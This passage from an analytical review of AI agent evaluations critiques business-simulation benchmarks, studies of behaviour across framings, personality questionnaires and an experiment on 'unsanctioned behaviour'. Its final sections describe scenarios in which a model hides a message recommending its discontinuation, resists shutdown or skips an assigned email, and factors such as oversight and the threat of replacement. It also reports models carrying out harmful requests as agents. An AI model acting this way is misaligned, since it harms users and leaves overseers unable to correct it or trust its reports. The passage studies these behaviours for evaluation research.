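| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with grid size. But a win rate of 40% over 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so even the 14-point gap between the two Gemini models on the 8×8 grid could easily be chance. The only large difference at every size is the failure of Qwen3, which used up its energy early on risky interactions.

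The main games also hardly test the fourth difficulty in the runs that models won. The agent's abilities change every 100 steps, but the four stronger models needed an average of 23 to 85 steps to win, so many of those games would have ended before the first change.

### Does any environment isolate its demand?

An environment isolates an ability if the failure disappears when the model no longer needs that ability and everything else stays fixed. Researchers call this experiment an ablation. It is a stricter test than whether the ability seems useful in the environment, which is all that designers may mean when they say an environment isolates it. Suppose a model goes bankrupt in 60% of runs when some clients cheat. If the rate falls to 5% once the model no longer has to detect the cheats, failure to detect them caused most of the bankruptcies. If it falls only to 50%, most of the bankruptcies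 had another cause, however often cheats appear in the transcripts.

Labelling the cheating clients in the client list would be better than removing them, because it would eliminate the need for detection without changing the economy. Removing them would also remove the penalties and wasted wages, so a model that was hopeless at detecting cheats would earn more too. MerchantBench could similarly reveal at once which orders will be refunded, while still deducting the money on the usual day, and CEO-Bench could show what each customer group is willing to pay.

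He and colleagues gave four models longer histories of 30, 40 and 50 turns, but never switched off the cheats. If forgetting caused most failures, longer histories should keep helping. Going from 20 turns to 30 more than doubled GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds and raised Gemini 3 Flash's by 27%, so forgetting may have hurt some of the models. However, GPT-5.4 did best with 20 turns, and all four models did worse once the history grew past their best length. With three runs per setting, part of this pattern could be noise.

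Chen and colleagues removed the competitor from CEO-Bench and found the game much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the one model they tested this way. This test has the same weakness as removing the cheats, because the competitor makes customers harder to please and its absence would help even a model that never adapts. They also shortened the game to 50 days, and no model they tried finished above its starting cash. They take this as a sign that models struggle with short-term goals too. But many investments need weeks to pay off, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing what a good strategy could earn in 50 days.

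Shi and colleagues changed the harness but not the delays, so the link between delayed feedback and failure in MerchantBench depends on their reading of the transcripts.

UltraHorizon has an ablation that looks like strong evidence. Luo and colleagues varied the number of hidden rules in Mystery Grid from one to five, gave GLM-4.5 unlimited attempts, and awarded 20 points for each rule it identified. They reported the score as a percentage of the maximum. Multiplying by the maximum recovers the points:

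| Hidden rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score (%) | 34.4 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Maximum points | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Points earned | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

From two rules onwards, the model earned the same number of points at every level, and its percentage fell because the maximum rose. If Luo and colleagues used 32 runs per level, as in their other experiments with GLM-4.5, the scores correspond exactly to 11, 9, 9, 9 and 9 rules found in total. They nevertheless conclude from the falling percentages that the model fails more because of the length of the task than because of the difficulty of each rule.

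The model found no more rules when there were five times as many to find, so something limited it. Memory failure could explain this, but so could stopping early, which the paper reports in several models. GLM-4.5 also failed about two-thirds of the time when there was only one rule to find, so the difficulty of each rule must be a significant factor.

The grid game has the best design. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka switched off every difficulty, then turned each one back on alone. This tests whether a difficulty can cause failure by itself. Removing one from the full game would test whether the failure depends on it. The results can differ, since noise and sudden moves might each be harmless alone but confusing together.

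They played only five games per setting. A model that wins 60% of its games in the long run will win all five about 8% of the time, and at most one about 9% of the time. Some of the odder findings, such as GPT-5.2 winning almost every game when the environment moved it every ten steps, may be luck. They also never varied the changes to the agent itself separately, so there is no evidence that the game isolates that difficulty.

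The company simulations also place some of the same demands on a model. CEO-Bench clears the model's history every simulated week, keeping only a memory file, and MerchantBench shortens long histories under ReAct. A model that takes poor notes could therefore fail in YC-Bench, CEO-Bench and MerchantBench for the same reason, even though their papers describe three different challenges.

### Do the environments rank models differently?

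If the environments test different parts of coherence, a model that does well in one should sometimes do badly in another. Few models appear in more than one paper. CEO-Bench and MerchantBench have six in common, which rank as follows:

| Model | CEO-Bench (best run) | MerchantBench, ReAct | MerchantBench, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3 | 5 | 1 |
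| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Between CEO-Bench and MerchantBench under ReAct, the differences are 0, 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. With Hermes the squares add up to 10 and ρ is 0.71. Between the two harnesses in the same shop they add up to 22, and ρ is only 0.37.

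Model rankings in the software company and the online shop match more closely than the shop's rankings under two different harnesses. But this comparison depends heavily on one model, Qwen3.7-Max, which ranks fifth under ReAct and first under Hermes. The standard deviation of its three Hermes results was 55% of their mean. Without this model, the three correlations become 1, 0.9 and 0.9.

Of the 720 ways to order six models, 21 (about 3%) would have a correlation of at least 0.83 with a given ranking, so the agreement is probably more than chance. But the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.05 to 0.98, so the rankings could be almost unrelated or almost identical.

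The choice of score matters just as much. Chen and colleagues rank models by their best run. Ranking them by average days before bankruptcy would put Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K2.6 in a tie for first, drop GPT-5.6 Sol to fifth, and make the correlation with MerchantBench under ReAct about −0.06. Survival isn't obviously the better measure, since Kimi K2.6 survived every run but had at most $43,598 left of its $1 million. An evaluator has to decide whether coherence means doing very well in one run or avoiding bankruptcy in all three.

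YC-Bench and CEO-Bench have only three models in common. Gemini 3 Flash beat Sonnet 4.6 in YC-Bench but lost to it in CEO-Bench, and Grok 4.20 came last in both. Spearman's rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.5, but half of all possible orders of three models would give a correlation at least that high, so the figure is nearly uninformative. YC-Bench has no models in common with MerchantBench, and UltraHorizon has none in common with any of the other three.

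In the grid game, the rank correlation across five models between the 8×8 and 10×10 grids is also 0.5, even though the two grids make the same kind of demands. A correlation of 0.5 or 0.7 between two environments is therefore weak evidence that they test different things. Running the same models under the same harness would make comparisons cleaner. *EcoGym* (2026) moves in this direction by putting three business environments (Vending, Freelance and Operation) behind one interface and testing eleven models.

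### Could general ability explain the results?

If a general factor explains performance, scores in these environments should agree. Two environments that each correlate at 0.9 with general capability and share nothing else will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is almost exactly the correlation between CEO-Bench and MerchantBench under ReAct. On this reading, each new simulated company is an expensive way to measure what ordinary benchmarks already measure.

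A partial correlation can test this by removing the effect of general capability, g, from the relationship between environments x and y:

r(x, y | g) = (r(x, y) − r(x, g) × r(y, g)) / √((1 − r(x, g)²) × (1 − r(y, g)²)).

With a correlation of 0.83 between the environments and 0.9 between each of them and general capability (g), the partial correlation controlling for g is about 0.1, so little remains for coherence to explain. If each environment correlated with g at only 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.73, and the environments would share something that general capability doesn't account for. Estimating these values with any confidence would take many more than six models.

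Some results are hard to explain by differences in a single ability. In YC-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro went bankrupt in two of three runs, while Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model from the same company, never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote no notes, though it surely could have, so its result may reflect its habits more than its ability.

The clearest disagreement between rankings comes from within one environment. *E-Commerce Bench* scores 18 models separately on skills such as bargaining, avoiding fraud and learning over the year. GPT-5.6 Sol turned ¥100,000 into ¥1.43 million, more than any other model, but came 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but only middling on profit. Ranking models only by money would hide these differences, even across several environments.

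Rankings also reveal little about a weakness that nearly every model shares. In the same simulation, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting better prices over the year when they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. An environment can expose that weakness without separating the models, so it isn't redundant just because its ranking matches another's.

A better test would compare how models handle the same demand in different environments. If avoiding cheats is a distinct ability, how well a model avoids fraudulent suppliers in E-Commerce Bench should predict how well it avoids cheating clients in YC-Bench, and should be a better predictor than its profit. Testing this would require running the same models in both environments and reporting how they dealt with cheats as well as their final balances.

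This table shows the best results from each paper. None of them includes GPT-6 Astra, the current leader on Vending-Bench 2. The UltraHorizon results are the oldest.

| Environment | Demand | Evidence of isolation | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YC-Bench | Detecting and remembering cheating clients | Partial: longer histories for four models, with mixed effects; cheats never switched off | Claude Opus 4.6: $1.27 million on average |
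| CEO-Bench | Inferring what customers want and waiting for returns | Partial: removing the competitor helped one model; hidden information and delays stayed | Claude Fable 5: $12.6 million in its best run (simple program: $15.8 million) |
| MerchantBench | Linking late refunds and reviews to earlier decisions | None: only the harness changed | Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes: RMB 59,460 on average (people: RMB 217,610) |
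| UltraHorizon | Testing explanations over many steps | Weak: more hidden rules lowered the percentage score of one model, but hardly changed the points it earned | Gemini 2.5 Pro leads two of three tasks with fixed steps (people score higher) |
| Grid game | Coping with partial views, a changing world, noise and changes to the agent itself | Right design for the first three, but five games per setting; none for changes to the agent | Gemini 3 Pro: 50% of 6×6 games and 38% of 10×10 games |

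## Does behaviour in one environment predict behaviour in another?

Evaluators can learn little from final balances about a model's propensities, such as how much of a windfall it will share. They can't test every situation in which a model will have to choose, so they test a few and assume the pattern holds in the others.

A model's choices can reasonably differ between two environments when the incentives differ. For example, it makes sense to buy more stock when storage is free than when it is expensive. The cleanest test of whether behaviour carries over therefore keeps the incentives fixed and changes only the description of the situation. Behavioural portability is the degree to which a pattern of choices in one environment predicts choices in another with the same incentives.

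### How to measure portability

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, write an environment as e = (x, z), where x is everything that affects the payoffs and z is everything else about the presentation. In an ultimatum game, for example, one player offers another a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the second player rejects the offer. The amount of money and the rules are part of x. The prompt's description of the money, for instance as a research grant or as an advance for a co-authored book, is part of z.

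If a model's choices depend only on x, a pattern found under one story should hold under another. The researchers, who work at the University of Chicago, tested this as follows:

1. They wrote 40 framings of each of seven economic games, mostly with ChatGPT's help.
2. They drew the amounts of money and other values in x at random, and collected many choices from each model in each framing.
3. They pooled the choices from several framings and fitted a linear regression that predicts the choice from x alone. This is the "imported" fit.
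4. They made a "local" fit in the same way, using 70% of the choices from a framing that the imported fit had not seen.
5. They used both fits to predict the remaining 30% of the choices in that framing, and measured how far apart the results were.

For the last step they used total variation distance. Let P be how often each combination of predicted and actual choice occurs with the imported fit, and Q how often it occurs with the local fit. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

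TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P − Q|.

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose a game has two actions, A and B, and a model chooses A in 60% of the test cases.

| Actual choice | Predicted choice | Imported fit | Local fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| A | B | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| B | A | 15% | 10% | 5 |
| B | B | 25% | 30% | 5 |

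The differences add up to 30 percentage points, and the distance is half of that, 0.15. The imported fit is right 65% of the time and the local fit 80% of the time, which is also a gap of 0.15. No other way of scoring these predictions from 0 to 1 could produce a larger gap. Dong and colleagues chose this distance so that they would not have to pick one scoring rule.

The model's actual choices are the same in both columns, so the distance measures how differently two sets of predictions match those choices. A distance of 0.15 doesn't mean that the model changed 15% of its choices when the story changed.

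### What the portability study found

Across the seven games and four models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1), the mean distance was 0.349. It varied greatly between games:

| Game | What the model decides | Possible answers | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Which of two gambles to take | 2 | 0.052 |
| Normal form | Which of two actions to take, when the payoff also depends on another player | 2 | about 0.20 |
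| Beauty contest | A number that should be close to a given multiple of the group's average | up to 51 | about 0.20 |
| Public goods | How much to put into a pool that four people share | up to 2,001 | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | How much to offer somebody who can reject the split | up to 200,001 | 0.480 |
| Dictator | How much to give to somebody who has no say | up to 2,001 | 0.525 |
| Trust | How much to send to a partner, who receives a multiple of it and may return some | up to 10,001 | 0.525 |

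Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the mean distance from 0.373 to 0.326. Nearly all of the improvement came from the normal-form game, where the distance fell by 80%. It rose by 21% in the ultimatum game, where the models usually reasoned about fairness, and different stories may have led them to different ideas of what was fair. The effect also varied within a single model, as reasoning lowered Gemma's distance by 85% in the normal-form game but raised it by 31% in the dictator game.

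Dong and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, in three games. Its distances were 0.049 in the lottery (compared with 0.025 for the best of the other models), 0.129 in the beauty contest (0.161) and 0.049 in the normal-form game (0.031). DeepSeek-R1 was close to the best in all three, but these were also the games with the smallest distances overall. The results don't show how it would do when it has to decide how much to give away.

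### How much of the distance is noise?

Dong and colleagues don't report a noise floor, the distance they would measure between the two fits if framing had no effect. It would be above zero because the fits come from different samples of choices and a model doesn't always answer the same question the same way.

A rough calculation suggests that the floor could be high. The study collected about 1.9 million choices, or around 800 for each combination of game, model, prompting style and framing, so a local fit uses about 560. Suppose a model in the dictator game gives more when it has more, and its gifts vary at random as much as they vary with the amount it has. The local fit would then be slightly off even if the story made no difference. The researchers sort predictions into 20 bins before comparing them, and an error of this size would move about 27% of predictions into a different bin.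 If nearly every gift were a different number of dollars, the distance would be about 0.27. With a third as much random variation, it would be about 0.09.

The number of possible answers also affects the measured distance. The researchers put predictions into bins but keep every exact action separate. The lottery has only two actions, so one prediction that moves up a bin can cancel out another that moves down. This cancelling is rarer in the dictator game when most gifts are different amounts. All four games with a distance above 0.4 have hundreds of possible answers or more, and the other three have at most 51. Some of the contrast between the lottery and the dictator game may come from how distance is measured.

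Importing a fit also seems to reduce accuracy much less than one might expect from a distance of 0.349. Dong and colleagues found that the imported fit's typical prediction error was, on average, only about 3% larger than the local fit's without step-by-step reasoning, and 1% larger with it. When they replaced linear regression with a random forest, which is more flexible, the distance rose to 0.611, but the errors were still only about 2% larger. They take this as a sign that their result doesn't depend on linear regression. But flexible methods also vary more from sample to sample, so noise alone would increase the distance.

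Noise can't explain everything, however. The framing does change what these models choose, usually by a modest amount and occasionally by a lot. In a separate test, the researchers predicted choices from x alone and then from x plus a label for the framing. On choices they had not used for fitting, where a useless label wouldn't normally help, the label raised the explained share of variance by 7.6 percentage points without reasoning and by 3.4 points with it. In the normal-form game without reasoning, it added 18.4 points.

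Fitting each half of a framing's data separately and comparing the two local fits would show how much of an imported fit's distance is noise. If the two local fits differed by 0.3, an imported fit with a distance of 0.35 would transfer almost perfectly.

### When should the story matter?

Dong and colleagues also connect portability to alignment, which here means doing what the evaluator wants. Suppose the evaluator cares only about x, and for each x there is exactly one best way to choose. They prove that a model which always chooses that way must be portable, because its choices don't depend on z. A model that isn't portable must therefore choose wrongly in at least one framing. But a portable model isn't necessarily aligned. For example, a model that keeps all the money under every story is portable, even if the evaluator wants it to share.

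The assumption that only x matters is reasonable for the lottery, since a 60% chance of $5,000 is worth the same whether the prompt calls it a gamble or a bonus scheme. It is harder to defend in the social games. The dictator game describes the money as a surprise performance bonus in one version and as leftover research funds in another, and a person could reasonably feel freer to keep the bonus. In the ultimatum game, the story can even affect how much money the proposer should expect. A co-author may insist on half of a book advance but accept less than half of a discretionary grant, so a proposer who wants to avoid rejection should offer a larger share of the advance.

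The games with the largest distances are therefore also the ones in which a sensible person might respond to the story. Giving people the same framings would help interpret the results. A model that shares more of the leftover budget than of the bonus would be following a common norm if people did the same, but its sensitivity would be harder to justify if people ignored the difference.

The choice of models is another limitation, since all five came out in 2025 or earlier and three of the four main ones are small. Current models usually reason before they answer, so the results with reasoning are probably a better guide to them. Those results suggest that framing has little effect on choices with a clear numerical answer. They are less reassuring about sharing and fairness, because reasoning made results worse in the ultimatum game and the study did not test a strong reasoning model there.

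### Does an agent work the same way on different tasks?

Each of the economic games involves a single choice. For longer work, an evaluator may want to know whether an agent approaches each task in the same way. Banerjee and Raichura (2026) studied this in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, using records of 9,191 attempts by six agent systems to fix software problems.

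They described each attempt by 12 features, such as its number of steps, how often it met an error, and how much of it the agent spent searching, viewing and editing files. Then they trained a program to predict from these features whether the attempt would succeed. For each attempt they calculated how much every feature raised or lowered the predicted chance of success, which gave a list of 12 numbers. They compared two attempts by the cosine similarity of their lists:

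similarity = (φ₁ · φ₂) / (|φ₁| |φ₂|).

The similarity between two attempts is 1 if the features pushed the prediction in the same directions and proportions, 0 if the two patterns are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. A system's consistency is the average similarity over all pairs of its attempts. The researchers calculated consistency across all tasks, and again for repeated attempts at the same task.

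| System | Attempts | Success rate | Consistency across tasks | Consistency on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 946 | 43% | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,938 | 38% | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4o | 116 | 25% | 0.814 | too few tasks |
| Llama 405B | 1,191 | 26% | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 2,000 | 17% | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| Llama 8B | 2,000 | 15% | 0.086 | 0.319 |

GPT-4o and the largest Llama system solved about the same share of tasks, but GPT-4o's consistency across tasks was 0.814 and the Llama system's was 0.071. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that consistency and success are separate properties. They are cautious about this pair because GPT-4o has only 116 attempts and the Llama systems all ran in the SWE-agent harness, which may have affected their behaviour.

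Banerjee and Raichura put more weight on the gap between the last two columns. The Llama systems behaved fairly similarly when they repeated a task and very differently when the task changed. Banerjee and Raichura describe them as reproducible locally but without a stable strategy overall, which goes further than the data allow. A one-line fix and a change to twenty files require different amounts of searching and editing, so even a very good agent should behave more consistently when repeating a task than across tasks. Low consistency across tasks could mean that the agent has no method, or that it adapts its method to the problem.

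Oddly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at the same task were less alike than its attempts at different tasks. The most likely reason is that the last column covers only the 60 tasks with at least three attempts, which may not be typical. For the same reason, the two columns aren't strictly comparable for the other systems either.

The size of the gap between the Claude and Llama systems also depends on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features without using the success predictor, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the proprietary ones were no longer distinct from the rest. They had trained the predictor on all six systems together, so its scores may partly reflect which system made the attempt. The predictor was also only moderately accurate. It scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study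 shows that two agents with the same success rate can work in very different ways, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the numbers are a poor basis for calling one agent ten times as consistent as another.

### Personality questionnaires

Asking a model about itself takes far fewer resources than watching it work. Researchers have given models questionnaires designed for people and reported that some models are more agreeable, anxious or cautious than others. If those profiles were accurate, one questionnaire could predict a model's choices in many environments.

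Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that models' apparent psychological profiles mostly reflect how a model uses the answer scale. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and 24 scales and tasks about risk, and compared the results with those from large samples of people.

The method relies on pairs of items that point in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Somebody who tends to agree with everything will agree with both. Let F be the average answer to items of the worrying kind, R the average answer to items of the calm kind, and m the midpoint of the scale. Then

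trait = m + (F − R) / 2,
response bias = (F + R) / 2 − m.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who answers 4 to an item about worrying and 2 to an item stating the opposite has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire that only asked about worrying would give both a 4.

Among 20,993 people, agreement with the worrying items (F) and agreement with the calm items (R) had a correlation of −0.82 for neuroticism, the trait that covers worrying. Among the models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with the worrying items also agreed more with the calm ones. Under the researchers' assumptions, a correlation of ρ means that response bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences among respondents, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five personality traits, the share was 9–16%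 for people and 81–90% for models. Five of the models answered every item with the same number.

The bias can also make a bad questionnaire look reliable. Psychologists usually trust a scale more if people's answers to its items agree with each other. Across the 29 scales and tasks, the models' answers agreed strongly when all the items pointed the same way and hardly at all when half were reversed. The correlation between the share of reversed items and this agreement was −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. A researcher could therefore make a model appear to have almost any profile by choosing which items to include.

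The problem remains when choices replace questions. If option B is always the riskier gamble, a model that tends to pick B will appear to prefer risk. This habit would even raise the model's score on a portability test, because it would pick B whatever the story.

Like factor analysis, the 81–90% figure describes differences between models, so it wouldn't reflect a trait that every model shared. But the models' trait scores in these data cluster near the middle of the scale, whereas a shared agreeable character would have pushed them towards one end.

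Most of the 56 models are open-weight and have 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models, which include Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, had less bias. Their bias matched the median person's on two of the five traits and was about twice as large on two others. Meyer and colleagues still found that the leading models' profiles shifted substantially between the two kinds of item. They also warn against concluding that models have no dispositions, because an item such as "I like to go to parties" may be the wrong thing to ask a program.

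### Do answers to moral questions predict actions?

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give an example from the TrustLLM suite, in which the model is a babysitter and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and following the parents' instructions. Picking the safe answer shows that a model is capable of recognising it. Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could be illegal but later proposed similar agreements.

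Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give four reasons why a model's answers to questions may not predict how it acts as an agent. An agent has to find the important facts among much other material, while a question states them. It builds its actions from many small steps, each of which may look harmless. It also adjusts to feedback. Finally, its harness adds memory and planning, which change how the model reaches a decision.

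Some of the evidence they cite is about capability, such as findings that tools help a model answer more questions correctly. This shows that harnesses change what models can do, which nobody disputes, but it is weak evidence about honesty or caution. Their most relevant evidence comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents. Kumar and colleagues found much the same for agents that use a web browser. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a model that had learned to misbehave, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

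These results show that the level of bad behaviour changes between chat and agent work, but not whether the ranking of models changes. If every model were 30 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests as an agent, chat tests would badly underestimate the danger but still identify the safest model. Testing whether the ranking changes would require giving a few dozen models matched questions and agent tasks and correlating the results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

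Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a comparison in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, though they tested advice rather than agents' actions. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires about traits such as empathy and impulsiveness into 2,262 realistic dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged this dilemma preferred to wait, while Grok 4 recommended booking.

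The researchers then asked 25 models how far they agreed with the statements and compared the answers with the advice the models gave. They used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that a model couldn't just follow an obvious norm. Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice.

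The mismatch on impulsiveness is weaker evidence than it seems. People were divided on these dilemmas, so a generally cautious model could choose the impulsive option in 55% of them without contradicting itself. The failure to predict the ranking is stronger evidence, but the models' similarity to each other may be partly responsible. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models, at least 83% of the answers agreed on average, even on dilemmas that split people evenly. If models hardly differ in what they recommend, no questionnaire can predict their order very well.

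### Evidence for lasting dispositions

The same study contains evidence that models do have stable tendencies. On the dilemmas that divided people evenly, a model asked 20 times gave the same recommendation more than 91% of the time on average. A model's advice can therefore be quite predictable even when its description of itself isn't, so an evaluator would do better to sample the advice than to ask the model what it tends to advise.

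Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, tried to measure how much of a model's character survives a change of instructions. In their method, models respond to everyday questions and dilemmas, and other models judge which of two responses better fits a written set of values, such as universal kindness. The judgments count for more if they come from models that themselves score well. If Tᵢⱼ is how much judge i trusts model j, the scores t satisfy

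tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ Tᵢⱼ.

Chang and colleagues tested five models with each of five personas, or instructions to act in a certain way: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the 25 scores, and the model for 21%. They see the 21% as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

The percentages depend on the choice of personas. Five personas that all asked for a polite assistant would have differed less, and the model's share would have been larger. The two shares also add up to 100%, which leaves no share for chance or for personas that affect one model more than another, so some of the 21% may come from those sources. But the result is a problem for anyone who tests a model without a persona and then gives it one. A company whose shop assistant will be told to act in a "corporate" way should test it with those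 instructions.

Changing the scenarios had a smaller effect. Chang and colleagues scored five models for kindness on questions from the online forum Reddit, opening messages that volunteers had written to chatbots, and moral dilemmas about AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all three. The researchers call the scores relatively consistent, but Grok 4 scored 91 points higher on the chatbot messages than on the Reddit questions, where only 148 points separated first from last. The rank correlations between the three sets, calculated from the published scores, are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Five models are too few to tell whether the ranking is stable across the sets or only weakly consistent.

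Those scenarios are all short texts, so they don't show whether the models would stay kind in a long agent task. When the researchers asked the models to rate themselves, the ranking changed markedly. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness but came sixth of eight in the judged ranking, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave itself the lowest rating and came third.

One explanation for these results is that models have habits tied to particular contexts instead of general values. A post in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter supports this with a test question in which a tourist in Thailand is choosing between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary. The question doesn't mention animal welfare, but people who compare the two online are nearly always arguing that sanctuaries are kinder. A model can complete that familiar argument without caring about elephants or noticing that the question is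 a test. Its answer would then be a poor predictor of what it would do when booking a whole holiday in which the trek was the cheapest activity.

The post also cites evidence for a more general tendency. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models began to act like villains in ordinary conversation, which would be surprising if every habit were tied to its own context. The post responds that these conversations were as simple as the elephant question. That limits how far the finding generalizes, but it doesn't explain why training on code should affect conversation at all. It seems more likely that models have a general tendency that training can shift and that instructions and settings often outweigh.

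## Which features of an environment change what a model does?

If a setting can outweigh a model's general tendencies, an evaluator needs to know which parts of the setting matter. Telling different stories about the same payoffs changed models' choices, usually modestly. In an April 2026 study, Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also changed what a model could gain or lose. They varied 12 environmental factors and measured each one's effect on "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions a model takes on its own that people would disapprove of.

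The study covers 11 environments, 23 models and 628,653 runs. The newest models are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are no longer current.

### The environments and factors

In GPU Procurement, the model drafts and sends emails for a company's staff. A director asks it to email a colleague with objections to a purchase of computer chips, which the colleague will order the next morning. The unsanctioned behaviour is failing to send the email.

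In another environment, the model reads a company's internal messages and picks out the important ones for the chief executive. One message recommends discontinuing the AI, and the unsanctioned behaviour is hiding that message. Two more environments reuse this scenario, one with a message against improving the AI and the other with a message against using it more widely. All 11 environments come from six scenarios, so they are less varied than they seem.

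Six of the factors are "strategic", meaning they affect whether misbehaving would serve a model's goals. The other six include instructions and details such as the date.

| Factor | What changes | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction (strategic) | Whether the model's instructions give it a goal | Large, nearly always an increase |
| Goal conflict (strategic) | Whether people's plans clash with that goal | Large, nearly always an increase |
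| Threat (strategic) | Whether the model faces replacement, a milder threat or none | Less consistent |
| Reasoning privacy (strategic) | Whether people can supposedly read the model's reasoning | Less consistent |
| Oversight (strategic) | Whether a person will check the model's actions | Rarely large, often not in the expected direction |
| Efficacy (strategic) | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything | Small, often not in the expected direction |
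| Instructions about misalignment | From encouraging creativity to forbidding deception and sabotage | Large, usually as instructed |
| Instructions about independence | From acting alone to consulting people | Large, usually as instructed |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | Depends on the developer |
| Reasoning tag | The label the model must put around its reasoning | Very small |

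The remaining two factors are the date and the advice on how to reason.

The researchers used a factorial design, setting each factor at random for every run, independently of the others. The factors have about 7.4 million possible combinations, but the researchers don't need to test them all. Runs with and without oversight have, on average, the same mix of other factors, so a difference between the two groups is evidence about the effect of oversight. The same runs also provide evidence about the other factors. Anthropic couldn't separate the effects of its changes to Claudius because it made them all at once.

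### Measuring an effect with odds

Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)))).

F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the 12 factors. The intercept b reflects how often a given model misbehaves in a given environment, and each c is the amount that a factor's setting adds or subtracts. The regression assumes that this amount doesn't depend on the other factors.

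The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and here they equal exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)). A setting that adds 0.69 to the exponent doubles the odds, because exp(0.69) is about 2. The researchers call this an odds ratio of 2:1. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, its odds are 5/95, or 0.053. Doubling them gives 0.105, which is a rate of 0.105/1.105, or about 10%. If a model misbehaves in 33% of runs, its odds are about 1 to 2, and doubling them gives even odds, or a rate of 50%.

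The same odds ratio therefore adds 5 percentage points in one case and 17 in the other. Percentage points can mislead when behaviour is rare. An increase from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5, while an increase from 50% to 54%, also 4 points, multiplies them by less than 1.2.

### Why compare changes?

A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may have weak self-preservation, or it may be reluctant to interfere in general. Järviniemi and colleagues propose comparing how often the model interferes when this could change the outcome and when it couldn't. If the model interferes to preserve itself, it should do so more often when it could prevent the shutdown. There is less reason to expect a difference if it has a general habit of interfering.

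A high rate is ambiguous too. Researchers who try enough prompts may be able to get a model to do almost anything, so a model that resists shutdown in one carefully written scenario may have no particular tendency to preserve itself. Removing only the threat of shutdown from the scenario would help show whether it affects the model's behavior.

### Circular analysis

Even this comparison can go wrong if researchers first tune the environment until the model misbehaves. Suppose they write 20 versions of a scenario that threatens the model, and the model misbehaves 5% of the time in every version. If they run each version 20 times, there is about a 79% chance that at least one version will produce three or more bad runs, a rate of 15% or higher. They keep that version, remove the threat, run it again and get about 5%. The threat seems to have tripled the rate, although it had no effect.

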